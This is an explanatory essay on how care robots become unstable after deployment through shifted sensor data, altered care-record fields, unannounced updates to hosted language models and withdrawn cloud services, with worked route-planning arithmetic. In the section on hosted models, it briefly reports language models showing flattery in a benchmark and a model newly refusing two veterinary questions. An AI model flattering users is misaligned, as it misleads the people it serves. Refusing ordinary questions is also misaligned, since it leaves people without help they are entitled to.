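# Keeping care robots stable after deployment: changing data sources, validation and opaque algorithms

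## What care robots do and what it means for one to become unstable

Care robots help older, ill or disabled people, or those who care for them, at home or in a care facility. Some hold conversations and prompt people to exercise or take medicine, some fetch and carry things, a few help people eat or move, and others connect people to a distant nurse or relative by video. Almost all act on data that comes partly from elsewhere, such as a map, a care record, a sensor under the mattress or a language model on a company's servers.

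Because of that dependence, a robot can work well when installed and, months later, start taking another route, skipping a reminder or answering differently, although nobody has touched it. Someone may have moved a sensor, or a supplier may have changed a model. The people in the room can see that the robot's behaviour has changed, but not why. Keeping a care robot stable means finding such changes before they do harm, and telling them apart from the changes of plan that a useful robot should make.

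### The robots, the sensors and the two settings

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) sorts care robots into five groups, which overlap considerably in practice. These include socially assistive robots, such as the humanoid Pepper, the robotic seal PARO and the tabletop companion ElliQ, which help people through conversation and company. Physically assistive robots, such as robotic arms, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons, act on the body or its movement. A clinician or carer controls a teleoperated robot from a distance, often to hold a video call while moving it around the room. Service robots deliver medicines or disinfect rooms.

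The chapter rates service robots as a minimal safety risk because they have little contact with patients. That is fair for robots that carry bed linen, but less obviously fair for those that handle medicines. Dispensing medicines is a well-established job for service robots, and *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (Masala and Giorgi, 2025) traces its move from pharmacies into care homes and private homes. One home product, the Pria, also recognises faces, responds to speech and connects the user to a carer. Masala and Giorgi describe robots that help with dressing and bathing as early work that has yet to enter normal use, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues find little or no physical manipulation in most care-home deployments. For now, instability in a care robot therefore mostly means a change in how it moves, speaks, gives reminders or raises the alarm.

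The fifth group is ambient sensors: cameras, microphones, radar, pressure mats and wearables that monitor a room or a person in the background. In practice they do most of the sensing, and the robot uses their data. Its behaviour can therefore depend on a pressure mat that another firm made and a cleaner lifts once a week.

Who notices a change depends on where the robot works. In a care home, staff are usually on site, make scheduled rounds and have a set procedure for escalating problems. Rooms repeat a few layouts, although chairs, hoists, wheelchairs and oxygen stands constantly change position. Private homes vary in floor plan, lighting and clutter, and the person receiving care may be alone for long stretches between visits. When something breaks there, help comes from a remote support line, whoever is nearby, or the household itself.

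Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that care homes have some access to in-house IT and maintenance teams. *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* (Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Britain where professionals said that homes generally have no dedicated IT specialist, that record software differs between homes, and that staff leave often enough that training them on a robot may not be worthwhile. Four professionals at one workshop are too few to generalise from, but anyone who plans to rely on on-site expertise should check that it exists.

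### A robot that brings the evening medicine

A hypothetical home robot helps a woman of 84 who lives alone, walks with a frame and has begun to forget things. At eight each evening the robot collects a dose from a dispenser in the kitchen, carries it to her bedroom and reminds her to take it. If she falls, it calls her daughter and then a response service. Two routes join the rooms, a short one along the hall and a longer one through the living room, and one can calculate how small a change in the map would make the robot switch routes. The robot uses its own laser scanner and microphone, a stored map, a pressure mat under her mattress, ceiling cameras that detect falls, the medicine schedule in her care record and a hosted language model that interprets what she says.

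An unexpected plan is riskier for this woman than for a healthy adult. She may fail to step round a robot in the wrong doorway or to remember her tablet without a reminder, and these difficulties are why she has the robot. Masala and Giorgi list missed falls, contradictory medical advice from a language model and tripping over a robot vacuum cleaner among the problems that endanger older people more than others. They also note that robotic pets can reassure people with cognitive impairment by behaving consistently and predictably.

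Small demands on users also add up. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes a comparison in dementia care in which people found a physical robot harder to deal with than a smart speaker or a face on a tablet, because they had to remember a name to wake it. Masala and Giorgi review a study in which older adults liked a robot with a warm manner, but trusted it much less after it made an error with medication, whether or not its manner was warm. A strange but harmless detour may reduce trust less than such an error, or may reduce it more in someone already unsure of what is going on around them.

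### From sensor reading to action

The system goes through four steps between the signal from the mat under the mattress and the robot's arrival at the bedside. First, the sensors provide raw readings. The laser scanner measures distances, the mat measures pressure and the microphone picks up sound. The software uses these readings to compute a state estimate, which is a working description of the situation, for example that the robot is at the kitchen door, the hall is clear, the woman is in bed and the dose is due. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can start. For example, the hall must be clear before the robot drives down it, and a person must be there before it gives a reminder. Finally, the robot acts through motor commands and speech, and the results show up in the next readings.

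The planner's only information about the world is the estimate. If one fact in the estimate is false, even a bug-free planner will produce a plan that fits the estimated situation rather than the real one.

Learned models, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of hand-written rules, now do much of the estimating. They recognise speech, find people in camera images, work out posture, flag falls and label the furniture on a map. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that models trained on public datasets often fail in real homes without extensive adaptation. They also describe how, after the estimating stage, reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) can adjust the timing of reminders, the robot's navigation and the threshold for calling a human.

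Care robots use foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, mainly for conversation. In the systems that Qiu and colleagues reviewed, the models typically add dialogue and reasoning to an existing robot and leave its movement software largely unchanged. A few interpret spoken commands to trigger a limited set of physical functions, for example in assistive feeding. Even the mobile and physically assistive systems do not yet combine perceiving a room, inferring the person's state and carrying out new physical behaviour in one continuous loop.

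Robotics in general has gone further. *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a review of 438 articles by Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), traces the field's move from language and vision models that supported a hand-engineered controller to vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and output movements. Such a model may produce no separate state estimate or plan for an engineer to read, and the review lists limited interpretability and diagnosability among the difficulties of foundation models. The medicine robot is less exposed to these difficulties, but if the woman says she will have the tablet later, the hosted model's interpretation of her words determines whether the robot waits, comes back in an hour or records a refusal.

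### Distribution shift and model drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a model and the data it now receives. If X is the model's inputs and Y is the outcome it predicts, then P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely an outcome is given an input. The common forms of shift differ in which of these three quantities changes. Both *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for detecting shift, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describe these forms for clinical prediction. The household examples that follow are invented.

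Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but their meaning stays the same. For example, the woman gets a bulkier walking frame, and its metal tubing hides half her legs in the images the fall detector receives. A body on the floor still means a fall, but developers trained the detector on few images like these.

In label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes, but the data each outcome produces look the same as before. For example, a woman may be weaker after a week in hospital and fall more often. Suppose the robot's fall detector catches 90% of falls and gives a false alarm on 1% of evenings without one. If she falls on one evening in 1,000, about 8% of alarms are real, but if she falls on one in 50, about 65% are. Although the detector has not changed, an alarm that used to warrant a quick question through the loudspeaker now warrants a telephone call.

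Concept shift changes P(Y|X), the relation between input and outcome. Suppose a care robot's software has learned from a patient's habits when to remind her to take a pill, and her doctor moves the dose from eight o'clock to ten. At eight she sits up in bed as usual and the sensor readings are the same as before, but a reminder would now be wrong.

Butler and colleagues hold that mixtures of these changes are more common than not in healthcare. They also describe another kind of change, which matters to anyone who replaces parts. P(Y) stays the same but P(X|Y) changes, as when new imaging equipment represents the same disease differently, or a new mattress mat gives a lower reading for the same sleeping woman. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators can see from the statistics that the data have shifted, but not why. They try importance weighting,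 a standard correction that makes some training cases count more than others, but it barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

This vocabulary comes from models that make predictions from a patient's data. It is harder to apply to a robot, because the robot's movements affect what it senses next. For example, when its route changes, its sensor readings change too.

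Model drift is a change in a model's performance over time, caused by a change in its data, its surroundings or the model itself. Shift is a change in the data, though many writers call it "data drift". Either can occur without the other. Butler and colleagues point out that models are naturally robust to some variations, so the new walking frame may do no harm. Performance can also change because a supplier replaces the hosted language model, even if the woman, her house and her sensors stay the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, cites simulations in which several kinds of shift, including the COVID-19 pandemic, significantly affected the performance of healthcare models.

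### When a change of plan is a fault

Replanning means making a new plan during operation, and it is often the right response to a real change. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) give two reasons to replan: observations differ from what was expected, or the goals change. They studied how to keep the new plan close to the old one, and in their experiments, adapting the existing plan preserved more of it than planning from scratch.

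Plan instability in a care robot is a change of plan, large or small, that no change in the person's needs, instructions or real surroundings justifies. This is more useful for a carer to know about than how closely the new plan matches the old one. A robot that abandons a delivery because the person has fallen is right to do so, even though the change is enormous. Arriving by a different door for no reason is plan instability, despite being a tiny change.

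If a user's walking frame blocks the hall one evening, a care robot is justified in going through the living room instead, though she may be startled to see it come from there. If she then moves the frame back to her bedside but the robot's map keeps the obstacle and it detours all week, the surroundings no longer support the route, and sound replanning has become instability. The case is harder to judge when the frame leans against the wall and leaves a gap barely wide enough for the robot. Small differences in the laser readings may then send it down the hall on Monday and through the living room on Tuesday. Either route is defensible on its own, but alternating between them is not, because nothing that matters to the user differs between the two evenings.

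The skipped reminder is a worse failure, though it looks better in the log. The mat has slid towards the edge of the bed and registers the bed as empty. The robot's state estimate then has nobody in the bedroom, so the planner drops the reminder because there is nobody to remind. Each step follows correctly from the one before, and the log looks the same as it would if she were out at her daughter's for the evening. But she is in bed and her dose is due, so this counts as instability, because the definition refers to her real surroundings and not to the robot's estimate of them.

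Settling the question therefore requires a source besides the planner's log, such as a camera, the number of doses left in the dispenser or the woman herself. The robot has the same difficulty while operating. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, keeping behaviour stable when inputs disagree or drop out is an unsolved problem.

A care robot can also be dangerous because it is too consistent. For example, it might continue its usual delivery while the person it cares for is lying on the living-room floor. A rule that penalised every change of plan would therefore be a bad one.

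### Validation, monitors and interpretability

The slipped mat also shows the difference between verification and validation, which people often confuse. Verification checks a product against its specification. Validation means gathering evidence that the robot does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. If the specification calls for no reminder when the mat reports an empty bed, the robot met its specification that night even though its user did not get a reminder they needed.

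The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for public comment and not an adopted standard, requires knowledge of the use, context and user for validation but not for verification. A manufacturer can therefore verify a robot at the factory but cannot finish validating it for a house that nobody there has seen. The outline also treats evaluation results as time-bound, because surroundings change and some AI systems keep changing too. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses an older definition from an international standard, which limits reliability to performing as required for a given time and under given conditions, and those conditions no longer hold once the mat has slipped.

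A runtime monitor is software that checks the robot's inputs, plans or actions during operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when it finds a problem. For example, it might detect that the mat is reporting an empty bed while a camera shows someone in it. A fallback is the simpler behaviour a robot switches to when its normal plan is in doubt. Here, the robot could drive to the bedroom door, ask aloud whether she is there, and ring the daughter if she doesn't answer.

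Afterwards, somebody has to find out what happened. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out why a system produced a given output. NIST distinguishes it from two related terms: transparency concerns what happened, explainability concerns how the system reached its decision, and interpretability concerns why, in terms that mean something to the user. For the skipped reminder, the answers would be that none came at eight, that the mat's reading was below a threshold, and that the software classed her as out. With a hand-written rule and a decent log, an engineer can find all of this quickly. If the hosted language model had cancelled the reminder after misreading a remark of hers, the log might contain only her words and the command the model returned. NIST names the complexity of large models as an obstacle to tracing individual outputs.

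## Listing the robot's data sources and the ways each can change

An engineer investigating the skipped reminder has to know that it depends on a mat under the mattress, made by another firm. These facts are easy to collect when the robot arrives and much harder to piece together after something has gone wrong, so the operator should list the robot's data sources before it starts work.

### What goes into the inventory

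The operator can start by listing the robot's decisions. The medicine robot decides which route to take, whether to give a reminder, when to call for help and how to respond to what the woman says. For each decision, the operator asks the manufacturer which inputs can alter it, and then where those inputs come from, because one data source can depend on another. For example, the ceiling cameras' fall alerts come from a learned model that the alarm company can update.

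Each source then gets an entry with a version number, a date and six facts. The first is the owner, meaning whoever can change the source, who is often not the person who pays for it. The second is the format, including the units and the default value the robot uses when no data arrives. The other four are the update schedule, the decisions that depend on the source, the signs that might reveal a change, and the people to tell about it. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends a similar record for every clinical release of a model, because preprocessing code, thresholds and software dependencies can alter the output as much as the model can.

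The closest published precedent comes from hospitals. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist of changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. For each change, it lists separately what a governance committee and frontline clinicians should look out for. The committee should hear about new equipment and IT systems, while clinicians should report changes the IT department may miss, such as a new template for notes. A private home has no committee, so the manufacturer's support line has to take on that role. Relatives and visiting carers take on the clinicians' role, and they need to know that a new mattress counts as a change.

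The owner of each data source also needs to know that the robot uses it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), an account by Google engineers of why such systems are costly to maintain, describes "undeclared consumers", systems that use another system's output without its owners' knowledge. A care robot can easily become one. For example, a pharmacist who changes how a record stores dose times has no reason to consider the robot unless someone has said that it reads the record.

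For the medicine robot, an inventory with invented entries might look like this:

| Data source | Owner | Format | Updates | Decisions that depend on it | How a change would show | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Robot manufacturer | Distances in metres | At service visits | Route, stopping | More stops and detours | Support line |
| Stored map | Installer | Floor plan with named rooms | Only when someone remaps | Route, where to wait | Detours when the hall is clear | Installer, daughter |
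| Pressure mat | Mat firm | "Occupied" or "empty" | Unannounced | Whether to give the reminder | "Empty" on nights she is at home | Visiting carer, support line |
| Ceiling cameras | Alarm company | "Fall" or "no fall" | When the company chooses | Calls for help | False alarms, or no sign at all | Daughter, response service |
| Medicine schedule | Pharmacy | Drug, dose, time | At each new prescription | When to fetch a dose | Leftover or missing doses | Pharmacist, daughter |
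| Hosted language model | Model vendor | Text in, command out | When the vendor chooses | Wait, return later or record a refusal | More refusals in the log | Robot manufacturer |
| Home network | Broadband company | Connection | Outages | Anything hosted elsewhere | Robot reports that it is offline | Daughter, support line |
| User profile | Daughter and care team | Walking speed, speech, routine | At care reviews | Timing, volume, handover | Repeated prompts, longer waits | Care team |

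Even a simpler robot needs several of these data sources. Associated Press' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Robbie, which rolls into a New Hampshire couple's living room several times a day and asks, for example, whether they want to exercise. Any robot with that job depends on a schedule, some knowledge of the rooms and a way to tell whether anyone is there.

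The owner column may be the hardest to fill in. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions run AI without a sustainable way to monitor it. It recommends a named owner and "stop rules", conditions for taking a model out of use. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, refers to the same gap in its title. If hospitals with IT departments struggle to say who monitors a model, a household with equipment from five firms is unlikely to find it easier.

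### Silent changes and visible failures

A visible failure stops the robot or produces an error that someone sees, while a silent change leaves the robot running on data that look normal. If the mat's cable breaks, the signal disappears and the robot can report a fault, but the slipped mat kept sending a valid "empty" reading.

The robot's software can turn a missing reading into a false one. If it treats a missing reading as zero, a broken cable looks the same as an empty bed, and the woman misses her reminder with no error in the log. The format entry should therefore state what value the software uses when no reading arrives. "Unknown" is safer than "empty" because it can prompt the robot to go and ask.

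Hosted models can also change with or without notice. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, vendors announce when they retire a model but may update a live one without publishing a list of changes. In the guide's example, a travel assistant starts to occasionally ignore one of its instructions. Monitoring that tracks only errors and response times would miss this because the assistant still answers promptly. Statistical tests on the incoming data can catch some unannounced changes, but only if someone has listed the inputs to test.

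### Sensors, maps and care records

A replacement sensor can work properly and still cause errors in the software that reads it. The best evidence comes from hospitals, and the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* collects several cases. In one, a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays relied heavily on the make and model of the scanner. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared images that matched on such details, so a hospital that bought new scanners could have suddenly made the model unreliable. Another case involves troponin, a protein that doctors measure in the blood when they suspect a heart attack. Older tests came back positive almost only after heart attacks, but newer, more sensitive ones are positive in a variety of conditions, so a result recorded under the same name no longer means the same thing.

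A new pressure mat could mislead the medicine robot in either way. Moving a sensor has a similar effect. For example, a ceiling camera knocked a few degrees sideways no longer covers the floor on the far side of the bed. Wear acts more slowly, and a scratched scanner window may distort the readings slightly more each month, too little to notice from one day to the next. The hospital cases show that the mechanism is real, but none involves a robot, so they don't show how often it operates in a bedroom.

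A stored map can become wrong when the house changes. The robot works out its position by matching distances from its laser scanner to the walls and furniture on the map. If the woman's daughter replaces a deep wardrobe with a shallow chest of drawers, the best match may be some way from the robot's true position. The planner then searches for a doorway in the wrong place and may register the hall as blocked. Several years of small rearrangements might cause the same problem, though one moved chair is unlikely to.

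Care records cause problems when a field keeps its name but its meaning changes. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. It suddenly became much less accurate because the data-management software was switched from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded identical measurements in a slightly different form. Once researchers had adjusted the inputs, the model worked with both products. Finlayson and colleagues also cite an analysis of insurance claims for more than 18 million American adults before and after a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes was adopted. In one in six diagnostic categories, the apparent frequency immediately jumped by more than 20%, although the patients' health had not suddenly changed.

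A robot that fetches medicine could face simpler errors of this type. For example, an update might change a field called "frequency" from the number of doses per day to the number of hours between doses. A 4 in that field would then mean a dose every four hours, or six a day, instead of four a day. Both dosages are plausible, so a check for sensible values would not catch the change.

Staff habits can alter the data too. One study in the supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test mattered more in a predictive model than the result did. If night staff in a care home started entering all the evening doses at the end of their shift, a robot reading the record at nine would find no evening doses, even if residents had taken them.

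### When the person's health changes

The inventory has a row for the woman because the robot relies on expectations about how she walks, speaks and spends her day, and illness can change all three. After a stroke, a speech recogniser that used to work well for her may miss half her words, and the log may fill up with apparent silences or refusals. If she walks more slowly, a normal trip to the kitchen can look like a problem.

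Dementia makes this harder, because abilities can fluctuate within a day as well as decline over years. In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) point out that most methods for adapting a robot to its user assume that the user's abilities and preferences stay constant. Many people with dementia experience "sundowning", or greater confusion, anxiety and agitation late in the day. A robot that learned a user's preferences from morning conversations could approach that person in the wrong way in the evening. Spoken reminders can work in the early stages of dementia, but Kubota and colleagues find physical cues and non-verbal sounds more appropriate in the late stages.

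A well-documented case of drift in clinical AI also began with a change in the patients. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the spurious alerts to dataset shift, because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

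Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

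These figures support the nurses' complaint, but they do not show how much worse the model had become. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left patients who were sicker on average, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct. The nurses still had to deal with them, and their reports got the alerts paused within weeks. A woman living alone with a robot has no colleagues around her to notice a similar problem.

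Hospitals may be able to detect such changes without waiting for complaints. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in which a monitoring system detected harmful shifts without needing confirmed diagnoses. The review also cites a study in which mistaking a change in the inputs for a change in how common the disease was, and recalibrating accordingly, made the model's probabilities less accurate. An inventory helps avoid this mistake because an entry such as "new mat fitted on 3 May" narrows down which type of change has occurred.

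### Hosted models that change under the same name

The operator has the least control over the language model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a vendor can change one. In version drift, the vendor keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for instance by altering its safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the vendor replaces or removes the model behind the name. In both cases, the robot keeps sending requests to the same name, and the replies may not reveal the change.

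Facchini tested this with a task unrelated to care. Models read a start-up's pitch and decided how much to invest, while only the founder's name and university varied. A year after the first test in September 2025, vendors had retired two of the four models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, received the same 5,400 prompts again in September 2026. Across nine measured effects taken together, its behaviour had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). For example, its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A third test five weeks later detected no further change.

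The shift was moderate, and no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. Facchini also cannot tell which of the two kinds of drift occurred. The vendors' notice periods are at least as relevant to a care robot, which may stay in service for years. They ranged from no notice to six months. Google released one of the models in August 2026 and by 8 October was routing requests for it to a successor.

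Other tests have found sharper changes over shorter periods. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares August and October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5, which had the same name in the vendor's programming interface both times. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours, such as flattery, as positive ones, and in October the ratio was about the reverse. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, but the older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that a difference in method does not explain the change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) provides weaker evidence. A dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but all eight June runs scored exactly zero, which could also point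 to a fault in the test.

An average score can hide a change of this kind. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that researchers tested in June and again in August with its version fixed. One component of its bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began to refuse two veterinary questions. After a comparable change, the medicine robot might still chat pleasantly but refuse to discuss tablets.

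A single odd reply is poor evidence that the vendor has changed anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. They also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. At the higher rate, a robot that heard the same remark every evening would interpret it differently about twice a month, even without an update.

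A new version of the model may also break its connection to the rest of the robot. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small, manual trial that moved the same programming tasks between versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some versions returned empty data files, one wrote in the wrong programming language, and others added explanations when the instructions asked for code alone. A robot that expects one of three fixed commands can't use a paragraph of prose. If the software reports an unreadable reply, someone will notice, but if it treats the reply as "no request", the robot will do nothing when the woman asks for her tablet.

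### Lost connections and withdrawn services

When the home network fails, the robot loses every source it reaches through that network. For the medicine robot, these include the care record and the language model. The operator should find out beforehand what still works without the network, especially whether the robot can call for help. An hour's outage is a nuisance in most homes, but the permanent loss of a service can leave the robot unable to do anything.

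Moxie, a companion robot that taught social and emotional skills to children, some of them autistic, depended on its maker's cloud service for all its interactive and learning functions. The maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 (AppleInsider, *The death of a robot designed for autistic children*) that it was closing. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* blamed the collapse of a funding round and told owners that the service would probably end within days. Warranties and repairs would end too, and the terms of service allowed the company to stop the service at any time without notice.

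The notice also told owners that Moxie's functions could not run locally, but some weeks later the company released software that let owners run the robot from home. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the cloud servers would stop by 30 January, and only robots with the latest update installed could switch to this software. Owners had to set it up themselves, without customer support, and the company referred questions to a Reddit group. Parents comfortable with computers could manage this, but many people who depend on a care robot could not. A robot that stayed switched off throughout January would also have missed the required update.

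Losing the robot can also be painful in itself. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of who people hold responsible for such losses, describes videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

A manufacturer can stop selling a robot but continue to support those already in use. Sony announced in June 2026 that it would end sales of its robot dog Aibo in Japan once stocks ran out, but would continue to provide parts, repairs and other necessary services, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). This matters to institutions as well as pet owners. Associated Press' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) shows a doctor and a nurse with an Aibo in use at a medical school in Kawasaki. For each hosted service, the inventory should therefore record how much notice the contract guarantees and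 what the robot can do without the service.

### Why changing one source can alter the effect of the others

Sculley and colleagues argue that the inputs to a machine learning model almost never act independently, and sum up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, a model may come to use all its other inputs differently. Adding or removing an input, or changing a threshold or a setting, can have the same effect. A row-by-row inventory can therefore give the false impression that each source acts alone.

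Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot adds up the evidence that the woman is in bed and concludes that she is when the total reaches 0.7. A pressed mat contributes 0.6, a camera image of someone lying down contributes 0.3, and the late hour contributes 0.2. While the mat is new, the mat and the hour together make 0.8, which is enough without the camera. Once the mat wears and contributes only 0.45, they make 0.65, and the robot also needs the camera image to reach 0.7. On evenings when she has already turned off the light, the camera can't detect her, so the total stays at 0.65 and she gets no reminder. An engineer who checked only the camera would find that it works as it did when it was installed.

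In this example the software's weights stay fixed. If the manufacturer later retrains the software on data from homes with worn mats, the weights will also change, and fitting a new mat could then cause new errors.

Improving a data source can cause errors if the software was set up to suit the old fault. Suppose the mat has always registered half the true load, and the installer has set the threshold for "occupied" at 15 kilograms to suit. A 20-kilogram suitcase on the bed reads as 10, so the robot correctly ignores it. If the mat firm then corrects the fault without telling anyone, the suitcase reads as 20, and the robot brings the woman's evening tablet to the bed while she is in the living room.

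Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has checked the new version, but they note that the copy can become stale. How much this matters for a care robot varies greatly between data sources. A week-old floor plan is usually harmless, but a week-old medicine schedule could mean the wrong dose. For the schedule, it makes more sense to freeze the format and the meaning of each field while letting the contents update. Sculley and colleagues also recommend regularly testing the system with one input left out at a time, so that engineers can remove any that contribute little. For example, an old bed sensor left plugged in after the new mat arrived is one more input that can go wrong.

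The paper reports engineering experience and does not measure how often these problems occur. Its slogan is also too strong for a robot made of separate parts. If the planner receives only the word "occupied" or "empty", recalibrating the mat can affect the plan only by changing that word. This limits how far a change spreads, but the planner can still receive the wrong word.

### The record of care-robot incidents

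Searches of research papers and news reports found no care robot failure traced to a moved sensor, an outdated map, an altered record field or a vendor's update to a language model. The closest case is Moxie, a children's companion robot that stopped working because its maker ran out of money. The evidence that such changes cause problems therefore comes mainly from hospital prediction models and tests of language models on text.

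This is weak evidence that care robots are safe from them. Someone has to notice a silent change before anyone can report it, and a carer who did notice might restart the robot, see it behave normally and not report it. Those searches also did not cover the registers where an incident might appear, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's reports on medical devices and the AI Incident Database. An operator can search these for the robot's model name and the names of the firms in the inventory's owner column.

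## Measuring how easily a changed input changes the plan

An inventory of what can change around a care robot doesn't show which changes will affect what the robot does. A mattress mat that reads two kilograms low might make no difference in one home for years, but in another it might cause the robot to cancel the evening reminder on the first night. The difference depends on how close the robot's decision already was to changing. For many planning algorithms, an engineer can calculate how close that is before anything goes wrong.

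### Near ties

A planner scores the available plans and carries out the one with the best score. If the hall route scores 0.94 and the living-room route scores 0.70, the readings behind those scores can vary considerably without changing the route. If the living-room route scores 0.939, a slight change in one reading is enough to send the robot through the living room instead. Because the planner has to choose one whole route, even a small change in its inputs can change the entire trip.

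A planner developed at the University of York is an example of how a care robot gets such scores. Stefanakos (2026) describes the work for a general audience in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*. The International Journal of Robotics Research published the study online in March as *Adaptive planning for assistive-care robotic missions* (2026). The planner represents the home as a graph, with nodes for places and edges for the routes between them. Each edge has a distance, a risk level and a probability that the robot will travel it successfully.

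*Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps of an earlier version. The software runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, and then a modified form that finds the path with the highest probability of success. Because Dijkstra's algorithm adds the weights along a path, whereas probabilities multiply, a common method is to give an edge with success probability p a weight of −ln p. The path with the lowest total weight then has the highest probability of success.

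The software then builds a probabilistic model of the robot following each of the two paths and passes both models to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM calculates the probability of arrival from each model instead of estimating it from trial runs, and the robot takes the path with the higher probability.

The planner also predicts where the person will walk and assigns a higher risk to the edges along that route. In one example from 2022, the robot's path crosses the person's predicted path, which lowers its probability of success from 97% to 40%, so the robot takes another path with a probability of success of about 96%. The change is justified if the person does walk that way. But the prediction is based on the shortest path, which someone steering a walking frame round a rug may not take.

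The York team tested the planner in simulation and on a TIAGo, a mobile robot made by PAL Robotics, in a home-like setting. The tasks resembled helping someone prepare a simple meal. Stefanakos reports that the robot moved between rooms, fetched objects, changed its path when it predicted a conflict with the person, and operated safely even when the person did not move as predicted. He gives no figures for how often it changed path unnecessarily.

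*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the technique, describes a long-running project that used related methods for robots in offices and care homes. The robots repeatedly recalculated their plans as their maps changed. Each recalculation could make a robot switch between two plans that were rated almost equally.

### How much change it takes to switch routes

Suppose, with invented figures, that the medicine robot plans its routes by probability of success. The hall route, A, has three edges. The living-room route, B, is longer in metres but has only two. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives:

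A = 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.941

B = 0.97 × 0.965 = 0.936

The robot therefore uses the hall. Then someone fits a new occupancy sensor there, which registers people slightly more often than the old one. The planner lowers the middle edge of A from 0.97 to 0.96, which reduces A to 0.931, and that evening the robot arrives through the living room. Nobody is using the hall more than before, so this is plan instability. If the sensor had instead detected a carer who now walks down the hall at eight every evening, the same switch with the same numbers would be sound replanning.

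The margin is the gap between the best score and the runner-up, here 0.941 − 0.936 = 0.005. The lowest probability one edge of A can have before the robot switches is its current probability multiplied by B/A, which is 0.9946. For the middle edge this gives 0.97 × 0.9946 = 0.9648, a fall of 0.0052. The new sensor lowered that edge by about twice as much. For the other two hall edges, a fall of almost the same size would reach the limit, while the living-room edges would have to rise by almost the same amount.

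An engineer still has to convert this limit into something a sensor measures, such as the number of extra detections per evening that would lower the edge by 0.0052. The engineer can ask the manufacturer for that conversion, since usually no one else can supply it. If the manufacturer will not disclose the scores, it may still be able to replay a recorded evening through the planner. The engineer can then change one input in small steps and note the value at which the plan changes.

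Testing one edge at a time can miss changes that affect all of them. If dust on the laser scanner lowers every edge in the house by 0.6%, A falls to 0.9243 and B to 0.9249, and the robot switches to the living room. A falls further only because the installer divided the hall into three edges and the living room into two. For the woman, neither route has become worse relative to the other.

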